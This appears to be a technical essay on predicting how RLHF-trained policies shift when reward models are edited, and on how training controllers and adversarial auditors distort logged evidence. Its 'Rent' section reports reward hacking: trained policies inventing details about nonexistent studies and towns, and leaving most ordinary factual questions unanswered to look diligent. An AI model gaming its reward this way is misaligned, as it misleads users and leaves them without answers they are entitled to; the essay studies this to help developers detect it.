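| A | 0 | 300 | 1.0 | 1.2 | +0.2 |
| B | 2 | 200 | 1.4 | 1.2 | −0.2 |
| C | 4 | 500 | 1.2 | 1.4 | +0.2 |
| D | 6 | 400 | 1.8 | 1.6 | −0.2 |

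The answers average 3 headers and 350 words, and the average change in score is zero. For headers, the covariance is

(−3 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.2 − 3 × 0.2) / 4 = −0.2

and the same calculation for words gives +10. If β is 0.5 and the policy reaches equilibrium, κ is 2, and the forecast is 0.4 fewer headers and 20 more words per answer. Reweighting the four answers exactly gives 0.38 fewer headers and 19 more words. Early in training the changes would be much smaller. With a learning rate of 0.01, κ is only 0.2 after 20 steps, for a forecast of 0.04 fewer headers and 2 more words.

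### Forecasting from prices

A more obvious approach is to ask how much score a feature earns. Wang and colleagues define the price of a feature as the average drop in score when they delete it from a response and leave every other character in place. An edit to the reward model changes these prices. In the economics of supply, a firm's response to new prices depends on how its products go together, and the corresponding forecast here is

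Δf ≈ κ · Σ · Δp

where Δp lists the changes in price and Σ is the table of covariances between the features. Wang and colleagues call this the price predictor and the earlier formula the covariance predictor.

In the example, suppose deleting headers shows that each one now adds 0.1 less to the score than it did before retraining. The variance of the number of headers is 5, so with κ at 2 the predictor based on this measurement gives 1.0 fewer headers. The covariance between headers and words is 150, so it also gives 30 fewer words, because answers with fewer headers tend to be shorter. The covariance predictor gave 20 more words. The two disagree because retraining also raised the scores of long answers, by 0.2 for every hundred words. Deleting headers can't reveal this change, since it barely affects an answer's length, and nobody can shorten an answer substantially without deleting content.

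The two predictors agree if the change in score is the sum of a fixed amount for each measured feature. Real reward models also depart from this because the effects of features interact. On 18,537 responses, deleting headers and bold text lowered the score by 0.174 standard deviations and deleting list markers lowered it by 0.028, but deleting all of these together lowered it by 0.485. Once a response contains a dozen formatting elements, one more adds little, and most of the loss comes only when all of them are removed. Measuring features by deleting one at a time therefore understates their combined effect.

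### The experiment

To compare the predictors, Wang and colleagues needed edits that changed the reward for features of a response by amounts they controlled. The policy was a 1.7-billion-parameter language model, and the reward model, the proxy, was built on the same base model. They started from six versions of the policy that had trained against the proxy for 600 steps. A typical response contained about 16 headers or bold phrases and 15 list markers; 39% of responses ended with a summary and 3% with a list of outside resources.

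They then retrained the proxy on its original 3,000 preference pairs and about 3,000 new ones. Most of the new pairs consisted of a response and a copy with one of these four features deleted. The labels were probabilities computed from the proxy's scores. For instance, if the proxy scored the version with headers 1 point higher, the label gave that version a 73% chance of being better. Training on these labels produced a placebo, a retrained reward model that should reward each feature as much as the original did. To raise the reward for headers by 4 points, the experimenters added 4 to the score difference before converting it to a probability, so the 73% became 99%.

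They made eight of these treated reward models, each with the reward for each of the four features either raised or lowered. The eight are a balanced half of the sixteen possible combinations, chosen so that each feature's effect can still be separated from the others. They also checked the implanted changes by deleting the features from the policies' own responses. For headers and list markers, 15 of the 16 changes in reward had the intended sign and were more than three times the background noise.

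Wang and colleagues trained each of the six policies for 50 more steps against the placebo. From each resulting policy, they started nine separate runs of 200 steps, one against each reward model, with the same prompts in the same order, for 54 runs in total. Before the first of these runs, they sampled 16 responses to each of 200 prompts from every starting policy, scored them with all nine reward models, and fixed their forecasts and analysis plan. They measured each outcome as the difference from the placebo run that started from the same policy.

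### How well it forecast behavior

The plan excluded any edit for which more than 10% of responses ran into the length limit, which ruled out two of the eight. Both raised the price of closing summaries and lowered the price of headers, and by the end 48% and 30% of responses ran into the limit. Excluding these edits favoured the price predictor, which performed much worse when Wang and colleagues put them back.

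The remaining six edits to four features gave 24 changes to forecast. In 20 of them the covariance had the same sign for all six starting policies, and by steps 160–200 all 20 had moved in that direction. The price predictor also got 20 out of 20, so the difference between the two lies in the sizes. Wang and colleagues measured the share of the response that each predictor explained, on a scale where a perfect forecast scores 100% and a forecast of no change scores zero:

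| Feature | Covariance predictor | Price predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Headers and bold | 71% | 87% |
| List markers | 91% | 66% |
| Length | 84% | 7% |
| All three | 82% | 50% |

The price predictor was better for headers but worse overall, because it failed on length. Two of the six edits lowered the price of headers. Headers then became rarer, by 1.5 and 1.7 standard deviations, and responses grew longer, by 1.3 and 1.5. The price predictor had forecast shorter responses, as in the four-answer example, while the covariance correctly forecast longer ones. For these two edits, the covariance would have been the better guide for a team that wants to know whether something else will take the place of the headers.

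The 82% is less impressive as a forecast of size than it looks, because Wang and colleagues chose κ to fit the same runs. But the best values for the three features were close (47, 41 and 49), and a single value for all three also explained 82%. The result does depend on which features are included. With length left out, all four deletable features included and the same κ for each, the price predictor explains 69% and the covariance predictor 38%. Wang and colleagues had not planned this comparison, and they attribute its result to the resource lists, which were so rare that they hardly responded to anything.

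A stricter test replaced the reward model with a better one, which is the edit teams make most often. Starting from three of the earlier starting policies, Wang and colleagues either continued training with the proxy or switched to one of three reward models trained on more data, two from the proxy's family and one from another. They kept the values of κ from the earlier runs. All seven changes with a consistent forecast went in the predicted direction. The covariance predictor explained 66% of the response, and 74% when they later added the other three policies. The largest miss was under the reward model from the other family, where the policy added about three times as many headers as forecast. All three upgrades made responses longer and more heavily formatted, as forecast, though a team might not expect this from a better reward model.

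Wang and colleagues also repeated the implanted edits with GRPO, a widely used training algorithm that divides each output's advantage by the spread of scores in its group. They adjusted the forecast by dividing the scores in the same way. The adjusted forecast got all 22 consistent directions right and explained 75% of the response, compared with 55% for the price predictor.

Within a prompt, responses with more headers also have more list markers, so the theory predicts that increasing the reward for either should increase both. Increasing the reward for headers did increase list markers early in training. But increasing the reward for list markers slightly reduced headers, probably because the reward model gives less credit for one kind of formatting when the other is present. Both effects faded by step 200.

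### Rent

Teams edit reward models to improve answers, so they care about changes in headers or length mainly as signs of whether answers have improved. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du et al., 2026) uses the economic term "rent" for the part of the score that quality does not justify. It defines rent as a response's proxy reward minus its gold reward, each measured in standard deviations. In economics, a firm seeks rent when it makes money by influencing its regulator without producing anything of value.

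In their experiments, 41% to 66% of the proxy reward that policies gained during training was rent. Its form depended on the reward model. One gave high scores to confident detail, and policies trained against it invented details about nonexistent studies, laws and towns in 97% to 100% of test questions. Another gave high scores to displays of diligence, and policies trained against it left 67% and 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, usually explaining how to look up the answer instead.

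Agreeing with a user's wrong suggestion also carried rent, because it lowered the gold reward and left the proxy reward about the same. Yet policies did not become more likely to do it. This follows from the covariance formula. If agreeing responses get about the same proxy reward as others, the covariance is near zero, and training does not make agreeing more or less likely, however much it lowers the gold reward.

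Since rent is a number attached to each response, like length, the same formula applies to it:

Δ(rent) ≈ κ · Cov(rent, Δr)

The team needs gold scores for its samples, but it doesn't have to guess which features the policy will shift toward. Such guesses can be wrong. On the responses with both kinds of formatting, deleting only the headers lowered the gold reward more than the proxy reward, so it raised rent by 0.14 standard deviations, while deleting all the formatting lowered rent by 0.27.

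### The horizon of the rent forecast

Wang and colleagues used the formula to rank the six implanted edits by their effect on rent. They compared this ranking with the actual one using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and −1 when one reverses the other. The correlation was 0.94 over steps 20–30, meaning that only one pair of neighbouring edits had swapped places, but it had fallen to −0.77 by steps 160–200. One edit cut the price of headers and raised that of list markers. The formula predicted that this edit would lower rent the most, and in the first 30 steps it did, by 0.03 standard deviations. By the end it had raised rent by 0.23, more than any other edit.

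A short trial run would have been no better. The actual rankings at steps 25 and 200 also had a correlation of −0.77, so a team that trained for 30 steps and picked the edit with the lowest rent would have picked badly.

With only six edits, a correlation as strong as 0.77 in either direction occurs by chance about one time in ten. But the reversal recurred in two further batches, with correlations of −0.60 and −0.83, and for every starting policy. Those batches reused the same six edits, so they show that the reversal is repeatable for these edits, but not how common it is among other edits.

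This did not happen with the three real upgrades. The forecast was that all three would lower rent, with the reward model trained on the most data lowering it most and the one from the other family lowering it least. That order held at steps 30 and 200. The size of the forecasts may be part of the reason. For the implanted edits, the covariance with rent was never larger than 0.009 in either direction, so the edits being ranked had almost the same initial effect on rent. For the upgrades, it ranged from 0.033 to 0.065, so it would take more drift later in training to overturn the forecast.

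The forecast also ranked 13 changes that Wang and colleagues had tried on the same kind of policy in the earlier study, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.99 over the first 150 steps. This is weaker evidence, because the outcomes were already known. Seven of the changes were random audits, most of which replaced the proxy reward with the gold reward on some responses and fined any excess rent. It is easy to forecast that heavier fines on rent will reduce it. The correlations of 0.80 to 1.00 within the four length penalties are more informative. For gold reward, the correlations over all 13 changes were only 0.28 to 0.51.

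### Why the ranking reversed

Wang and colleagues call their analysis of the reversal exploratory because they did it after seeing the results. Almost all of the late rise in rent came from a fall in gold reward, while the original proxy's scores barely moved. The policies were getting worse in some way that the measured features did not capture. Given how each feature relates to rent, the observed changes in features should have lowered rent by about 0.01 on average, but rent rose by 0.12.

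They first suspected the scale of the rewards. The main runs used an algorithm that does not normalise scores, so a reward model with more widely spread scores acts like a higher learning rate, and the treated models' spreads differed by a factor of up to 1.56. When they ran a batch with equal spreads, the early forecast became perfect, but the late ranking still reversed.

The late rise in rent did correlate with how far the policy had moved from its starting point, measured as KL divergence beyond the placebo's (r = 0.77 to 0.89 across the three batches). The policy moved furthest when the edit reduced the reward for headers. In those runs, the number of headers first fell about as forecast, but by step 200 it had fallen by two to three times the forecast amount.

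This suggested that reducing a penalty moves a policy far, and that quality falls as the policy moves further. Wang and colleagues tested the idea in 27 new runs, using one reward model that increased the penalty on formatting and another designed to reduce it by the same amount. The policy did move further when the penalty was reduced, for each of the three starting policies and at each of three values of β. But gold reward did not fall with distance, so this first proper test supported only half of the explanation.

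They then recalculated the covariance on fresh samples from the policies at step 400 of these runs. After the reward for formatting was raised, the incentive to add formatting had shrunk to 68% of its original value at the highest β, about as much as it had for a policy trained against the placebo. After the reward was lowered, the incentive to remove formatting had doubled. At a lower β it had changed sign, so the reward model meant to discourage formatting now rewarded it more than the placebo did, and they do not know why.

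A covariance measured at the start of training describes only the incentive at that point, because training changes which responses the policy gives, and the new responses can have a different covariance with the same change in reward. Wang and colleagues recommend tracking the KL divergence during training and repeating the calculation at a checkpoint. This adds little compute, since all the sampling, scoring and reward-model training took under 100 hours on specialised chips, compared with about 2,950 for the policy training. But a checkpoint exists only once a run has begun, and they don't yet have a way to forecast the later incentive before then.

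### How far the policy moves

The two derivations gave κ as 1/β at equilibrium and nη early on. These are the two ends of a single curve. If one feature is free to move and the policy drifts back towards the reference policy with a force proportional to β, its response after n steps is

Δf(n) ≈ Cov(f, Δr) · (1 − exp(−ηβn)) / β

For small n this is close to nη · Cov(f, Δr), and for large n it levels off at Cov(f, Δr) / β. Doubling β should therefore leave the initial slope unchanged and halve both the final level and the time to approach it.

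Wang and colleagues tested this with an edit that raised the price of headers and list markers. They trained three policies for 400 steps at each of three values of β, with a placebo run alongside each, and fitted a curve of this shape to the extra formatting per response:

| β | Final level (extra elements) | Time constant (steps) | Initial slope (elements per step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0025 | 7.4 | 42 | 0.150 |
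| 0.005 | 6.0 | 28 | 0.122 |
| 0.01 | 3.9 | 17 | 0.137 |

The initial slope showed no trend with β, as both derivations predict. The response also levelled off, which it would not do if κ grew with every step. For a policy at equilibrium, however, raising β fourfold should have cut the final level from 7.4 to about 1.9, and it fell only to 3.9.

To explain this, they propose that training has a second pull towards the starting point, of strength β0, on top of the KL penalty. It might come from the limited size of each update or from the clipping that training algorithms apply. Replacing β with β + β0 in the formula lowers the final level, especially when β is small. The best fit was a β0 of 0.0065, larger than the penalty in two of the three settings. With that value, the policy would stop at 28%, 43% and 61% of the response that the KL penalty alone would allow, in order of increasing β.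 Adding this one parameter fitted the three curves nearly as well as giving each curve its own level and time constant. Estimates from individual policies were much less precise, ranging from 0.0034 to 0.0186.

The 27 runs with matched price changes were a harder test of this idea, because Wang and colleagues fixed the forecasts in advance using β0 = 0.0065. After the price rise, the final level again fell with β more slowly than it should at equilibrium, and the best fit for β0 was 0.0029. But the response reached only 35% to 60% of the forecast. After the price cut, the best fit was zero, with no sign of the extra pull. At the highest β, the policy removed about 90% as much formatting as the KL penalty alone would imply. At the lowest, it first added a little formatting, then removed it quickly after about 150 steps, while its responses grew until every one hit the length limit. Early on,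 the policy's rate of response to the cut, relative to its response to the rise, was also only about half the forecast. So β0 fairly summarizes what happened after two price rises, but nobody has found a mechanism behind it.

In these experiments, the KL formula would have set κ to 200, four times the values that fitted the 200-step runs. Wang and colleagues therefore advise teams to fit κ to a past edit in the same training setup, and otherwise to trust only the signs of the forecast changes.

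### When the reward model is retrained

All of this evidence comes from one small policy, prompts from one dataset and features that simple rules can detect. The longest runs lasted 400 steps. The new reward model also stayed fixed after the edit, which is a more serious limitation for predicting a loop whose parts adapt. In iterated RLHF, the developers would refit the reward model to the policy's new responses, and the Δr that the team had measured would no longer apply.

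There are good reasons to refit the reward model as the policy changes. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show that a reward model trained on the original policy's responses is generally not the best available one for a later policy's responses, even with unlimited data. A reward model that cannot represent human preferences perfectly must make some errors, and training concentrates them on responses the original policy rarely writes. They retrain the reward model in stages on the same comparisons, giving more weight to pairs of responses that the current policy has become more likely to write. This needs no new labels, and it improved the final policy on a summarisation task and a chatbot task. If a team refits its reward model this way, a covariance computed from the first set of scores can go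 out of date both because the policy has moved and because the reward model has changed.

The earlier example of raters who tire of headers shows roughly how large the error can be. The policy used headers in 73% of answers, β was 0.5, and the team took 0.5 off the score of answers with headers. For a feature that is either present or absent, with share s, the covariance with such a penalty is −0.5 · s(1 − s), or −0.098 here. Dividing by β gives a forecast drop of 20 percentage points. The share fell by 23 points with the reward model frozen, which is close to the forecast, but by only 15 points once the raters had adapted.

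If the team knew how the raters react, it could correct the forecast. In that example, every point by which the share of headers fell added 0.01 to the score gap in their favour. Writing x for the change in the share, and using s(1 − s) / β = 0.393, the settled response satisfies

x = 0.393 · (−0.5 − x)

which gives a fall of 14 points. The raters' reaction is the −x inside the bracket, and it corresponds to the refitting that the steering term describes. Samples from the current policy and scores from two frozen reward models contain no information about it. To measure it, the team would have to change the policy, collect new preferences on its responses and refit the reward model at least once.

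## When a controller holds a training quantity at a target

A team has to measure how raters react to a policy, but developers write some of a loop's other feedback themselves, such as an automatic controller that takes a few lines of code. When a controller is running in a settled loop, the quantity it controls barely varies in the records, and the correlation between the controller's setting and other quantities can have the opposite sign from the setting's actual effect. An engineer therefore needs to know whether a controller was running before using the records to predict anything.

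### Controllers in training code

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, describe an early controller for the KL penalty. They had noticed that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences, which made the runs hard to compare. In some experiments they therefore adjusted β during training:

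e = (KL − target) / target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

new β = β · (1 + 0.1e)

No single update changes β by more than 2%. The target KL divergence was 6 nats (the unit when using natural logarithms) for a policy trained to write vivid descriptions and 10 nats for one trained to write cheerful text. For summarisation, β was fixed.

Each update multiplies the previous β, so the corrections accumulate, and β stops changing only when the KL divergence equals the target. After a change in the reward, the KL divergence therefore returns exactly to the target, even though Ziegler and colleagues call this a proportional controller. An engine with a Watt governor, by contrast, runs slightly slower under a heavier load.

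Other controllers act on entropy, which measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability over possible next tokens. When entropy falls close to zero, the policy keeps giving nearly the same answers and learns little from them. Developers can add a bonus for entropy, but its weight is hard to choose. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes a test of five fixed weights. Entropy eventually shot up and the model collapsed with the four largest weights, while entropy sank towards zero with the smallest. In another test, entropy fell on one set of mathematics problems and rose on another with the same weight. The Skywork team therefore adjusted the weight after each step, raising it by 0.005 if entropy was below 0.2 and lowering it by 0.005 if entropy was above 0.2. *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (2018) had already introduced a similar scheme, which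 adjusts the weight, there called the temperature, to satisfy a constraint on entropy.

A third use is to limit unwanted behavior. Developers set a limit on how often the policy may break a rule and penalize violations with a weight called a Lagrange multiplier. The multiplier rises while violations exceed the limit and falls while they are below it, though never below zero. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) points out that this is integral control, in which the setting follows the running total of past errors. In their experiments, the violations and the multiplier often oscillated a quarter of a cycle apart. Two regular waves offset this way have zero correlation over a full cycle, so the penalty and violations could look unrelated in the logs of such a run even though each drives the other. Stooke and colleagues damped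 the oscillation by making the multiplier also respond to the current error and its rate of change.

### Which recent recipes use them

Several recent teams have weakened or dropped the KL penalty, and so no longer need to control its weight, β. The Skywork team set β to zero for its released models after finding that a β of 0.001 in the second stage of training pulled the policy back to the reference and stalled progress on a mathematics benchmark. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) omits the penalty because the policy and the reference model would not both fit in the memory of two GPUs. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the best strength varies by domain, and for mathematics a weak penalty or none can work better. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the KL divergence grew gradually during the training of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model.

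Some recent papers still use adaptive KL control, however. *BoostAPR* (2026), which trains models to repair computer programs, adjusts β to hold KL at 0.1. *Adaptive Information Control for Search-Augmented LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses an adaptive β when training with PPO and a fixed β of 0.01 when training with GRPO. Training libraries also still include the 2019 rule. OpenDILab's *kl controller* implements it, and AgentScope's *trinity.algorithm.kl_fn.kl_fn module* includes it but leaves it off by default.

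Entropy controllers have attracted new interest. In *Revisiting Entropy Regularization*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) note that most recent work on training reasoning models omits the entropy bonus because a fixed weight is fragile. They set the target at a fraction of the run's initial entropy, which depends on the base model, the data and the sampling temperature, and they give harder questions a larger bonus. Their 4-billion-parameter model averaged 51.1% on four mathematics benchmarks, compared with 43.9% under plain GRPO. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also proposes an adaptive controller. *STARE* (2026) strengthens the training signals that raise entropy when entropy is below target and stops doing so when it is above, so entropy oscillates around the target.

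*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) uses constraint multipliers for simulated driving and mathematical reasoning, and *SafeDojo* (2026) uses them for robot control. *SafeDojo* sets the KL coefficient β to zero but adjusts a safety multiplier throughout training, so a recipe with no KL penalty can still have a controller.

### A sign reversal, by illustrative calculation

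Suppose that the scores of the reference policy's responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. At the optimum of the KL-penalised objective, each response's probability is multiplied by exp(r/β). For a normal distribution, this moves the average score up by σ²/β and leaves the spread unchanged, so

reward gain = σ² / β

KL = σ² / (2β²)

If a controller holds KL at 8, the second equation gives β = σ/4, and the gain is 4σ. Suppose a team has records of two settled runs that used different reward models. In one, σ was 1, so β settled at 0.25 and the gain was 4. In the other, σ was 2, so β settled at 0.5 and the gain was 8. Across the two runs, the gain rises with β at a slope of +16, which makes it look as if a heavier penalty increases reward.

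If an engineer switched off the controller in the run with σ = 1 and raised β by hand from 0.25 to 0.3, the gain, which is 1/β, would fall from 4 to 3.3. Extrapolating from the records would instead predict a rise to 4.8. With the controller off, the slope at β = 0.25 is −16, whereas the slope in the records is +16. Both slopes have size σ²/β², which the controller holds at twice its target.

A wider spread of scores raises both β and the gain, which misleads the team. Measuring the gain in standard deviations would not solve the problem, because both runs would then have a gain of 4 and β would appear to have no effect.

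The exact numbers assume that scores are normally distributed. Real scores are unlikely to follow that distribution as far out as four standard deviations above the reference policy's mean, where it would place only about one in 30,000 of the policy's responses. Ziegler and colleagues also found that their policies fell well short of the estimated optimum after two million training samples, although longer training largely closed the gap. The reversal itself requires only that a heavier penalty lowers the gain for a given reward model, and that more widely spread scores raise both the gain and the β that the controller settles on.

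### Nudging, clamping and moving the target

Suppose the engineer wants a larger gain in the run with σ = 1 and considers halving β to 0.125. There are three ways to do this.

Changing β once and leaving the controller on has no lasting effect. If β is lowered, KL rises above the target and the controller raises β again. If the policy reached its optimum after every update, Ziegler and colleagues' rule would bring β back to within 1% of 0.25 in about 40 updates. Their style runs had about 1,950 batches, so at one update per batch, the effect of a change made midway through a run would disappear long before the end. A team that stopped ten updates after the change would still see much of the extra reward and might think it was permanent.

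With the controller off and β fixed at 0.125, KL rises to 32 and the gain rises to 8. The straight line through the two settled runs would have predicted a gain of 2.

The engineer could also leave the controller on and raise its target from 8 to 32. Then β falls to 0.125 by itself, and the gain is again 8. The clamp and the new target lead to the same place, but they respond differently if the team later switches to a reward model with twice the spread:

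| Action | β | KL | Gain | Gain after σ doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| Set β to 0.125 once, controller on | 0.25 | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| Clamp β at 0.125, controller off | 0.125 | 32 | 8 | 32 |
| Raise the target to 32, controller on | 0.125 | 32 | 8 | 16 |

The causal-ordering procedure that Blom and Mooij describe gives a graph for each action. While the controller is on, the equation KL = target contains only one unknown, so it comes first in the ordering. KL and σ then determine β, and β and σ determine the gain.

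- **Nudge:** target → KL → β → gain, with σ → β and σ → gain. The value to which the engineer set β appears in none of the resting equations, so nothing in the graph changes.
- **New target:** the same graph, with the change entering at the target and passing along every arrow from there.
- **Clamp:** β → KL and β → gain, with σ → KL and σ → gain. The target no longer affects anything, and the arrow between KL and β has reversed.

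### Which view predicts the result

β acts on itself only through KL, so if the policy adjusts quickly compared with β, the controlled loop belongs to the class of models for which Dash proved that clamping gives a wrong graph. Cutting the arrow from KL to β in the settled graph leaves KL attached to its target, so the graph predicts that KL will stay at 8, but it rises to 32. The graph still predicts the right gain if the team knows σ, because the formula for the gain is the same with and without the controller. Plotting gain against β across runs is a separate mistake, because it leaves out σ.

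The labelled equations of Mooij and colleagues predict all three results. The equation KL = target is labelled β because it describes when β stops changing. Clamping β replaces that equation with β = 0.125, and the other two equations then give a KL of 32 and a gain of 8. Weinberger's approach also works. It uses the settled graph for changes of target but no longer uses it once someone clamps β, because the clamp disables the controller.

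The game-theoretic approach treats the controller as one more component that responds. The nudge raises the gain while the controller is held fixed, but has no effect once the controller has responded. All these methods fail if the analyst isn't told about the controller, because a table of settled values for β and the gain doesn't show that it exists.

A controller also changes the forecast for a reward-model edit. The covariance forecast passed its tests in experiments that kept β fixed, but a controller can move β. Suppose the number of headers has a standard deviation of 1 and a covariance of 0.5 with the old reward, whose σ is 1. An edit raises the covariance to 0.6 and doubles σ to 2. If β stays at 0.25, headers increase by 0.1/0.25 = 0.4 standard deviations. But a controller that holds KL at 8 raises β to 0.5. The shift in headers relative to the reference policy then falls from 0.5/0.25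 = 2 to 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, so headers decrease by 0.8 standard deviations.

If features and scores are jointly normal, the general formula for the change in a feature f under a KL controller is

Δf = √(2 · target) · σf · (new correlation − old correlation)

where σf is the standard deviation of the feature and the correlations are between the feature and the reward. An edit that doubles every score leaves these correlations alone, so the policy ends up where it was. A team with a KL controller should therefore base its forecast on changes in correlation, which can have the opposite sign to the covariance.

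### When congestion stops revealing a slow server

Control can hide a fault in a computer network. Xu and Mendelson (2024), in *Learning Service Slowdown using Observational Data*, study a dispatcher that sends each new job to the server with the shortest queue. Operators commonly look for a slow server by comparing average queue lengths. When a server slows down, its queue grows at first, but the dispatcher then sends it fewer jobs, and its queue becomes hard to tell from the others. Xu and Mendelson call this "adaptive information erasure".

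They prove that the problem gets worse as the system approaches full load. Their proof covers a broad class of statistics, each computed from one server's own queue lengths, and a rule that flags a server when its statistic stands out by a set proportion. The probability that this rule works reliably falls to zero for any size of slowdown and any fixed number of samples. In one simulation with 30 servers at 95% load, server 15 slowed down in the fourth of nine periods, and the plots of average queue length looked much the same before and after.

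Xu and Mendelson detect a slow server from the dispatcher's decisions. For each snapshot of the queues, they work out where the dispatcher would send the next job, then count how often it would choose each server. In the same simulation, server 15's count stood out clearly from the fourth period on. As the load approaches capacity, the ratio of a slow server's count to a healthy server's approaches the ratio of their speeds. If one of ten servers ran at 40% of normal speed, it would receive about 4% of the jobs and each of the others nearly 11%.

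The proof assumes that the servers are otherwise identical, that at most one has slowed down, and that the system has already settled. Its guarantee is also conservative. For the ten-server example near full load, it requires about 60,000 independent snapshots for 99% reliability, although far fewer should normally be enough to tell 4% from 11%.

Xu and Mendelson suggest that hospitals may have the same problem. Crowded emergency departments divert ambulances to less crowded ones, so a well-run department takes in extra patients and can look as congested as a badly run one. They recommend also counting how often each department diverts patients and how many diverted patients it receives.

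In a training loop, KL corresponds to the queue length and β to the dispatcher's decisions. In the illustrative calculation, KL was 8 in both runs, and only from β could you tell that the second reward model's scores were twice as spread out. The Skywork team's comparison of sampling temperatures 0.6 and 1.0 shows a similar pattern. With the team's controller on, the plot shows entropy staying around 0.2 in both runs, but the model trained at 0.6 learned more slowly. Someone who looked only at the later entropy values could conclude that sampling temperature makes no difference.

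### Checks before reading the records

The easiest check is to list every controller in the configuration, with its target and the setting it adjusts. Finding an option marked "adaptive" is not enough, because it may not be in use. In verl, the library documented in *Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO)*, the adaptive KL controller adjusts a KL penalty inside the reward, and that penalty is off by default. verl can also apply the KL penalty as a separate loss, with its own coefficient.

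A controller can be running without holding its quantity at the target. With the 2% limit on each update, a β that starts ten times too low needs at least 117 updates to reach the right value. The Skywork controller applies its bonus only when entropy is at or below 0.2, and a safety multiplier at zero has no effect on a policy that is already within the limit. The Skywork team also found that entropy remained unstable under control when it took many gradient steps on each batch, and advises against using the controller in that case. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023), a PPO run with adaptive KL control lost reward partway through because the policy had moved so far that the penalty dominated. Measurements from the middle of such a run don't show the controlled resting state or the effect of a fixed β.

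Teams should also log each controller's output at every step. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons on reinforcement learning, recommends treating a fall in entropy or reward as an alarm, and warns against comparing entropy across datasets. But a working entropy controller would prevent the fall in entropy by continuing to raise the weight on the entropy bonus, so the team should set an alarm on that weight too.

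Finally, the team can vary the targets. If it keeps the reward model with σ = 1 and runs the loop at KL targets of 2, 8 and 32, β settles at 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, and the gain is 2, 4 and 8. The gain now falls as β rises, and the three points lie on the same curve that clamping β would produce, because β shifts while the reward stays the same. In the two original runs, the reward changed as well. *Event-Driven Reinforcement Learning Enables Long-Horizon Control in Semiconductor Fabrication* (2026) includes a small experiment of this kind, comparing entropy targets of 98% and 50% of the maximum while the temperature adapts. The higher target gave better results on all three measures of factory performance.

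With several controllers, changing one target can also move the settings that the other controllers adjust. One cause, according to Girgis and colleagues, is that GRPO divides the combined score by its spread. Suppose the score combines a reward and two penalties, all uncorrelated, with equal spreads and a weight of 1 each. After the division, each has an effective weight of 0.58. If a controller raises the first penalty's weight to 3, the effective weights of the reward and the second penalty fall to 0.30, even though their set weights are still 1. The second penalty's controller may then have to raise that penalty's weight to keep violations within the limit. Girgis and colleagues avoid this by standardising each component before weighting it. A team that still divides the combined score should change one target at a time and record all the penalty weights.

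Varying the coefficient directly, with the controller off, is still useful because it measures how clamping the coefficient affects outcomes that the formulas leave out. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that human ratings of policies trained with a range of KL coefficients were best at around 0.01 to 0.02 and poor at both 0 and 2. A team that relied only on the illustrative calculation, in which a smaller β always gives more reward, would have set the coefficient too low.

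## When the other component is an opponent

An opponent can hold a quantity as steady as a KL controller holds the divergence, even though no programmer gave it a target. If one part of a loop gains when another loses, each keeps adjusting to the other, and a change aimed at one side may end up altering only the other side's behavior. Adversarial training has this structure, but the effect is easiest to see in a simple game about law enforcement.

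### The inspection game

A person decides whether to break a rule, and an inspector decides whether to check. Breaking the rule gains 1, but anyone caught pays a fine of 4. Checking costs the inspector 1, and catching a violation is worth 5. If violations happen with probability s and inspections with probability i, the average payoffs are

violating: 1 − 4i

inspecting: 5s − 1

Without inspections, everyone would break the rule, which would make inspecting profitable, but if the inspector always inspected, nobody would break the rule and inspecting would be a waste. The only equilibrium is where both expressions equal zero, with inspections 25% of the time and violations 20%.

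If the fine doubles to 8, the payoff from violating becomes 1 − 8i, which is zero when i is 12.5%, so the equilibrium inspection rate falls by half, from 25% to 12.5%. Violations stay at 20% because the inspector's payoff hasn't changed. If inspections had stayed at 25%, each violation would have lost 1 on average and violations would have stopped.

Tsebelis (1990), in *Penalty has no Impact on Crime*, argued that this holds under a wide variety of conditions, and that a government wanting less crime should change the incentives of the police. In the example, raising the value of a catch from 5 to 10 would cut violations from 20% to 10% and leave inspections at 25%. Other theorists questioned how general the result is. Pradiptyo (2007), in *Does Punishment Matter?*, rebuilt the payoffs using findings from empirical studies and concluded that the severity of punishment may affect offending.

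Causal ordering gives the same answer as the algebra. The inspector's equation, 5s − 1 = 0, describes when the inspector stops adjusting, but it contains only s, so it determines the violation rate. The violator's equation then determines the inspection rate. The violation rate therefore adapts perfectly to the fine, as the bathtub's outflow does to a wider drain. A law requiring inspections 25% of the time would act as a clamp, replacing the inspector's equation, and the fine would then deter violations. In Hammond and colleagues' terms, the inspector can adapt to a pre-policy change in the fine but not to a post-policy one.

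An AI team could face the same problem if it penalised a policy for each fault an auditing model found and reduced the auditor's reward for each audit. Raising the policy's penalty might only make the auditor check less often.

### What people do in the laboratory

*Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009) tested the prediction on 196 people at the University of Leipzig. In each of 30 rounds, a computer sorted them into new groups of four, made up of two people who could steal from each other and an inspector for each. A theft gained the thief 5 points and cost the victim 10. Inspecting cost 5 points and catching a thief earned 10, so the predicted theft rate was 50% whatever the fine. The fine was 6 points for half of the rounds and 25 for the other half, and the predicted inspection rate was 83% with the low fine and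 20% with the high one. Half of the sessions started with the low fine and half with the high one.

The observed ranges below cover the middle half of the rounds:

| | Predicted | Low fine first | High fine first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft, low fine | 50% | 54–66% | 64–72% |
| Theft, high fine | 50% | 33–46% | 44–52% |
| Inspection, low fine | 83% | 48–56% | 54–64% |
| Inspection, high fine | 20% | 31–40% | 42–56% |

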